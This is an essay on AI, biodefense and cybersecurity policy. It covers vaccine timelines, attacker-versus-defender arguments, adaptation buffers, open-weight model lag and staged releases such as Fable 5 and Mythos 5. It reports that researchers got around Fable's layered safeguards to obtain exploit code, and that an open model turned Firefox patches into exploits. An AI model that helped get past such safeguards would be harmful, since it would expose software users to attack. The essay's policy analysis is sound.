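Eli Lilly developed its first COVID-19 antibody quickly, and most of the time was spent after discovery. Its partner AbCellera received blood from a recovered patient in late February 2020 and found hundreds of candidate antibodies within weeks. The first volunteer received the chosen antibody on 1 June, and American regulators authorized it for emergency use on 9 November. If an AI model had designed the antibody on the first day, patients would have had it a few weeks sooner. Five months after authorizing it, regulators revoked permission to use it alone because new variants of the virus resisted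 it. AI might help more with replacing a failing antibody, if regulators let a company switch to a close relative without repeating every trial.

The same limit applies to vaccines. Even for the first mRNA COVID-19 vaccine, human trials and the review of their results took about 80% of the time before authorization. AI can help choose trial sites and analyze results, but it can't make volunteers encounter the virus sooner.

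Laboratory work also slows down researchers who use AI. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them what to do next. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided. The agents often had the necessary knowledge, since one-sentence hints helped them, but they didn't recognize when to apply it.

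AI helps least with the last steps, making vaccines in bulk and getting people to take them. A chatbot might persuade some reluctant patients, but others may distrust a vaccine more if they hear that AI designed it.

OpenAI is trying to give defenders an advantage in the earlier steps. In May 2026 it launched the Rosalind Biodefense program, which gives vetted developers and government partners free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites projects on disease surveillance, epidemic modeling, medical countermeasures and non-drug protections. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the aim is to have tools working before the next threat emerges.

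The program is a direct example of spending prompted by a feared harm, and it comes from a company whose products contribute to the fear. Six months is too short for any medicine begun under it to have reached patients. Surveillance and modeling tools could show results much sooner, and a fair measure would be how many days they cut from the response to an ordinary outbreak.

### Does biology favor the attacker?

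Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that attack has a built-in advantage in biology. A contagious disease spreads without further effort from whoever released it, while defenders must organize detection, treatment and vaccination for enormous numbers of people. Unless they are extremely fast, much of the harm is done before they can respond. Amodei also argues that people with the skill to make biological weapons have rarely wanted to use them, and worries that AI could give that skill to people who do.

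*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that giving attackers and defenders the same AI favors attackers if making a pathogen is quicker than developing and distributing a cure. It concludes that governments should keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, much as they restrict the materials for nuclear weapons.

The harm model used for software understates this problem because it is based on a constant monthly harm from attacks, whereas harm grows exponentially early in an epidemic. If infections double every week, an outbreak will be 16 times as large when a defense arrives four weeks late. Saving time early is therefore unusually valuable, since detecting the outbreak one week sooner halves the number of infections when the response begins.

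Kapoor and Narayanan reply, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that information alone is not enough for a biological attack. An attacker also needs materials, specialized equipment and practical know-how, and governments can act on these now. They recommend better screening of DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for gaps. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't depend on stopping the spread of models.

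Amodei's argument concerns what happens after a release, while Kapoor and Narayanan's reply is mostly about preventing one. Their controls would not speed up a vaccine, but they reduce the number of attempts and the chance that one succeeds, which matters most when a single success could be catastrophic. The main disagreement is therefore over how long those controls will keep working as AI improves.

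The Active Site trial supports Kapoor and Narayanan, because 95% of novices with AI failed even with a fully equipped laboratory. The later finding that bad advice caused some of the failures weakens that support. Practical know-how is the least secure of the three barriers because a better model can erode it without any change in the law. Governments have more control over materials and equipment, but the gaps in screening law show that they have only partly used it.

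Difficult laboratory work slows defenders as well as attackers, but defenders have more steps to complete. A vaccine developer must prove that a product is safe and effective and then make enough of it for millions of people. An attacker doesn't need regulatory approval and may need to succeed only once.

### Alarm without an attack

Software companies and armies improved through repeated failures. In biodefense, only natural outbreaks and small attacks offer this kind of practice. Health workers learn a great deal from outbreaks such as Bundibugyo about running trials and tracing contacts, but much less about countering an opponent who might release a disease in several cities at once. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people and led to years of biodefense spending, but nobody can count on the next attack being small enough to learn from.

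Waiting for an incident is therefore a poor plan, even if governments would fund the response generously. Suppose a catastrophic attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, and governments would build an excellent defense within two years of the first one. The chance of at least one catastrophic attack in the next decade is still about 10%. A faster response would not lower this figure, because it would begin only after the first attack.

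Alarm has to come from tests instead, such as laboratory trials, mock orders to DNA makers and rehearsals of a vaccine campaign. Tests have already prompted some changes that a few organizations could make cheaply, including the developers' safeguards and the repairs to screening software. They have not yet produced steady funding for trials and factories. In the summer of 2025, while companies were adding safeguards against biological misuse, the American government canceled its mRNA vaccine projects.

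A weak test result can also reassure people too much. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma." Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. If few participants in a trial succeed with or without AI, governments still face both risks.

Tests also take time. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February. The explanation based on participants' conversations with the models followed nine months later. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in biology, as they do in hacking, people could download models about as capable as those in the trial by the time the results appeared. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models, but defenders get much more warning from an eight-week trial that ends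 before a model's release than from one that starts afterward.

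## Giving defenders a head start

A test result helps defenders only if they have time to act on it. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a new model can release the model anyway, try to withhold the capability for good, or delay its release so that defenders can prepare. Toner argues for the delay, which lengthens the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have before the capability spreads.

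### Why restriction only buys time

Toner separates two aims that people often confuse. A government may want to track the most advanced models of the day, which is feasible because few companies can afford to train them. Or it may want to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, away from criminals. The second aim gets harder every year because the capability gets cheaper to reproduce. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

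Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the falling cost with a simple formula. If a developer spends i dollars on computing power for training, the model's performance p is:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips do, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms do. From 2006 to 2021, the computation that a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test every nine months. Together, these rates would divide the cost of a given performance by about 3.6 each year, or by 160 over four years. The actual cost of passing that test fell slightly faster, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. At the calculated rate, a capability that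 costs $100 million today would cost about $8 million in two years and $600,000 in four.

Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same progress also gives the biggest spenders better models, so they usually reach a new capability first. This lead creates the buffer, during which defenders with the best models can look for flaws that weaker models can't yet find. Pilz and colleagues warn that a better model may not be enough in fields such as biotechnology, where attack could be much easier than defense.

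Most people don't have to wait for training to become cheap, though, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the benefit of its spending. In practice, the buffer ends when one of the few companies able to train a nearly leading model publishes one.

What defenders do with the buffer matters more than its length. Suppose a defense takes 12 months to build and install, and a capability spreads five months after it first appears. Defenders who start when it first appears will be exposed for seven months, while those who wait for it to spread will be exposed for 12. Delaying the spread by another three months would cut the first group's exposure to four months but only postpone the second group's 12. A credible forecast three months before the capability appears would help the first group as much as the delay, and Toner recommends both.

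She acknowledges that this may not work. Critical infrastructure may be too hard to fix in time, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances." She also limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

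In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She suggested DNA screening and medical countermeasures, among other things, though she stressed that she is not an expert on biosecurity. The US government has used the time poorly so far. Since then, it has canceled its mRNA vaccine projects and issued a screening policy that won't be in full force until October 2027.

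### How far behind open-weight models are

For hacking, the latest estimate of the gap is about five months. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published its model's weights in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

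Other estimates from 2026 range from three months to eight. They come from CAISI, the American government's testing center, from the research group Epoch AI in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Source and date | What it compares | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
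| CAISI, April | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
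| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are.

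Open-weight models are also cheap to use. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Low prices make it easier for a small charity to check its own website and for criminals to try thousands of targets.

The buffer is already over for at least one important skill. In October, Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

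### Staged release, from GPT-2 to Fable

OpenAI began a staged release of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, publishing only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Two graduate students had already released their own copy of the full-sized model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so the buffer lasted six months. Researchers used the time to study how believable people found the text and to build detectors. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. The episode showed that a company could stage a release, but it was a weak test of whether staging prevents harm, because the widespread misuse people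 had feared did not occur that year.

The next major test involved a more dangerous capability and the US government:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives selected defenders access |
| 2 June | The Trump administration issues an executive order on AI and security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders |
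| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both new models |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems check each request, and an older model answers any that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around these safeguards. They had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

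The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the ban would also have covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards.

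Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including its own weaker models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, the controls kept very little from attackers while denying defenders Mythos 5 for two weeks. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the controls were unnecessary, but outsiders with access to the report could check its claim about the other models by giving them the same task.

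After the dispute, Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models for testing. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Such a scale might have helped officials judge the Amazon report before they acted.

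Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says the June order provides for federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the White House's review framework as voluntary and reports that it doesn't yet cover open models. The government can therefore use the review to lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of the first closed model, but not by delaying a company's later release of similar weights.

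Selected defenders had about seven months with Mythos Preview, counting from April, before anyone could download a model as good at hacking as its successor. Large companies fixed many flaws in that time, but open-source maintainers had barely begun fixing the ones Anthropic sent them.

### The case for lasting limits

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes lasting limits to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists, which it argues is in every state's interest. Governments would track advanced AI chips, developers would protect their models' weights from theft, and AI companies would block malicious requests, as DNA synthesis companies refuse dangerous orders. The strategy relies on deterrence to restrain rival states.

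Their best argument against relying on a buffer is that a few months is too short for slow defenses, such as a cure for a new pathogen. Toner replies that lasting limits wouldn't work either. Controls on chip exports can reduce the number of companies that build enormous computing clusters, but they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. A government that tried to prevent that would need increasingly intrusive surveillance.

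Both sides could be right about the same capability. Governments would then have to control something that AI doesn't make cheaper, such as the materials an attacker has to buy.

### The case for resilience

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defenses. They also expect restrictions to keep expanding. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to license model releases, ban some open weights and limit online access to closed models, then do something similar for the next technology.

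They cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government eventually dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The policy also did lasting harm to defenders. Companies had written deliberately weak encryption to satisfy the export rules, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force some websites to use it.

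Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, so their disagreement with Toner is fairly small. They think governments prefer restrictions because a president can impose them alone, whereas resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. That is reassuring about many of AI's effects but worrying for defense, because attackers can act before a hospital's management approves new protections.

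The Stimson Center essay adds that restriction concentrates power in a few companies and agencies. A government that can block a model for safety reasons can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, so suspicion is reasonable, though the essay doesn't establish a political motive for the June controls. The essay also warns that other countries may turn to Chinese models if Washington can cut off American ones overnight. It still accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

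The essay has weaker evidence that restriction takes money from defense. It cites the administration's proposal to cut $700 million from CISA, the cybersecurity agency, for 2027. But the administration had already proposed cutting nearly $500 million in 2025, before Mythos existed, so the restrictions can't have started the cuts. Withholding a model also costs the government very little, so it could have paid for both restriction and resilience. The two are more likely to compete for officials' attention than for money.

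Bernardi and colleagues instead propose reducing the harm from capabilities that do spread. For attacks on infrastructure, their suggestions include spare capacity, quick repair plans and compensation for victims. These measures are especially useful when the buffer is too short. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer even if it never installs the patch.

### The case for open release

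Supporters of open models argue that wide access lets more people find and fix problems. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Cisco has released open-weight models designed to find flaws in code.

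An organization can run such a model on its own computers without sending confidential code to anyone, and no government or supplier can switch it off during an emergency. The June suspension made that advantage much clearer.

Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case doesn't refute this, because Hugging Face has many AI engineers. It shows that open models help capable defenders, but most victims of the PaperCut attack had nothing like that expertise.

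The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after what people called "Black October", a month of critical flaws in widely used software. He says that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialize, but that more people and resources were also going into patching. He interprets reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign of "the system working", but they could equally be a sign that it is close to failing. The number of people responding matters less than whether they shorten the time that victims stay exposed.

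### Whether a warning is enough

If alarm drives defense, keeping a capability secret could leave defenders complacent, but a private demonstration can create urgency without spreading the capability. Anthropic's April announcement alarmed people about Mythos, a model that almost nobody could use. Within eight weeks, an administration that had strongly favored light regulation issued its executive order, and the Stimson Center essay attributes the change to Mythos.

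It helped that outsiders could confirm the danger. AISI tested Mythos Preview and saw one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. In 2019, by contrast, many researchers suspected that OpenAI was exaggerating GPT-2's dangers for publicity, and few could examine the full model. Similarly, software companies used to dismiss flaws as theoretical when researchers withheld the details.

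However, much of the government's response to Mythos targeted the models. According to the Stimson essay, the June order's instructions on improving cybersecurity were vague. Officials had reacted similarly to the H5N1 papers, by writing rules for future research.

Official forecasts have had mixed results as well. In June, leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Even with a forecast of how long they have, officials still need to decide which agency should act and who should pay.

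Diffusion doesn't reliably solve that problem either. The slowest organizations leave flaws unpatched for months while criminals are exploiting them, so they aren't waiting for the threat to become more public. Restriction probably reduces their urgency very little, because they had little to begin with. The loss of urgency is a bigger risk at well-run organizations that would have responded to a visible threat but don't believe a private warning. Independent tests with published results can convince many of them.

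### Who gets early access

Developers usually give early access to large organizations, because a big software company can fix a flaw for millions of customers and a developer can vet 100 organizations much more easily than 100,000. When the government partly relaxed the June controls, more than 100 American companies and agencies were the first to get Mythos back. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners at the end of the month, although a flaw in common software endangers people in every country that uses the software.

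Independent researchers and small open-source projects can use Fable, but Anthropic set the model's safeguards to block many requests that are probably harmless, including some searches for vulnerabilities. A volunteer checking a program for flaws may therefore get an answer from a weaker model, while a criminal can download an open-weight model and easily remove its safeguards.

Some developers are widening access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced in November, introduces a model for finding and fixing flaws, which OpenAI is offering to a growing group of trusted defenders. Z.ai, a developer of open-weight models, has also offered security companies early access to GLM-5.3. Any organization that has to apply for access still needs somebody with the time and knowledge to do so.

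Schools, hospitals and small government agencies are the most likely to miss out on a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at such organizations, and to extend rewards for finding flaws beyond technology companies' products. A school would learn from testing what is wrong, but it would still need someone to fix it.

Developers could choose partners by how many people each one can protect, instead of by size or nationality. That would favor the small companies that run computer systems for hundreds of schools or clinics, and the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source programs. A school doesn't need access to Mythos if its supplier can use the model to find flaws and fix them on the school's server.
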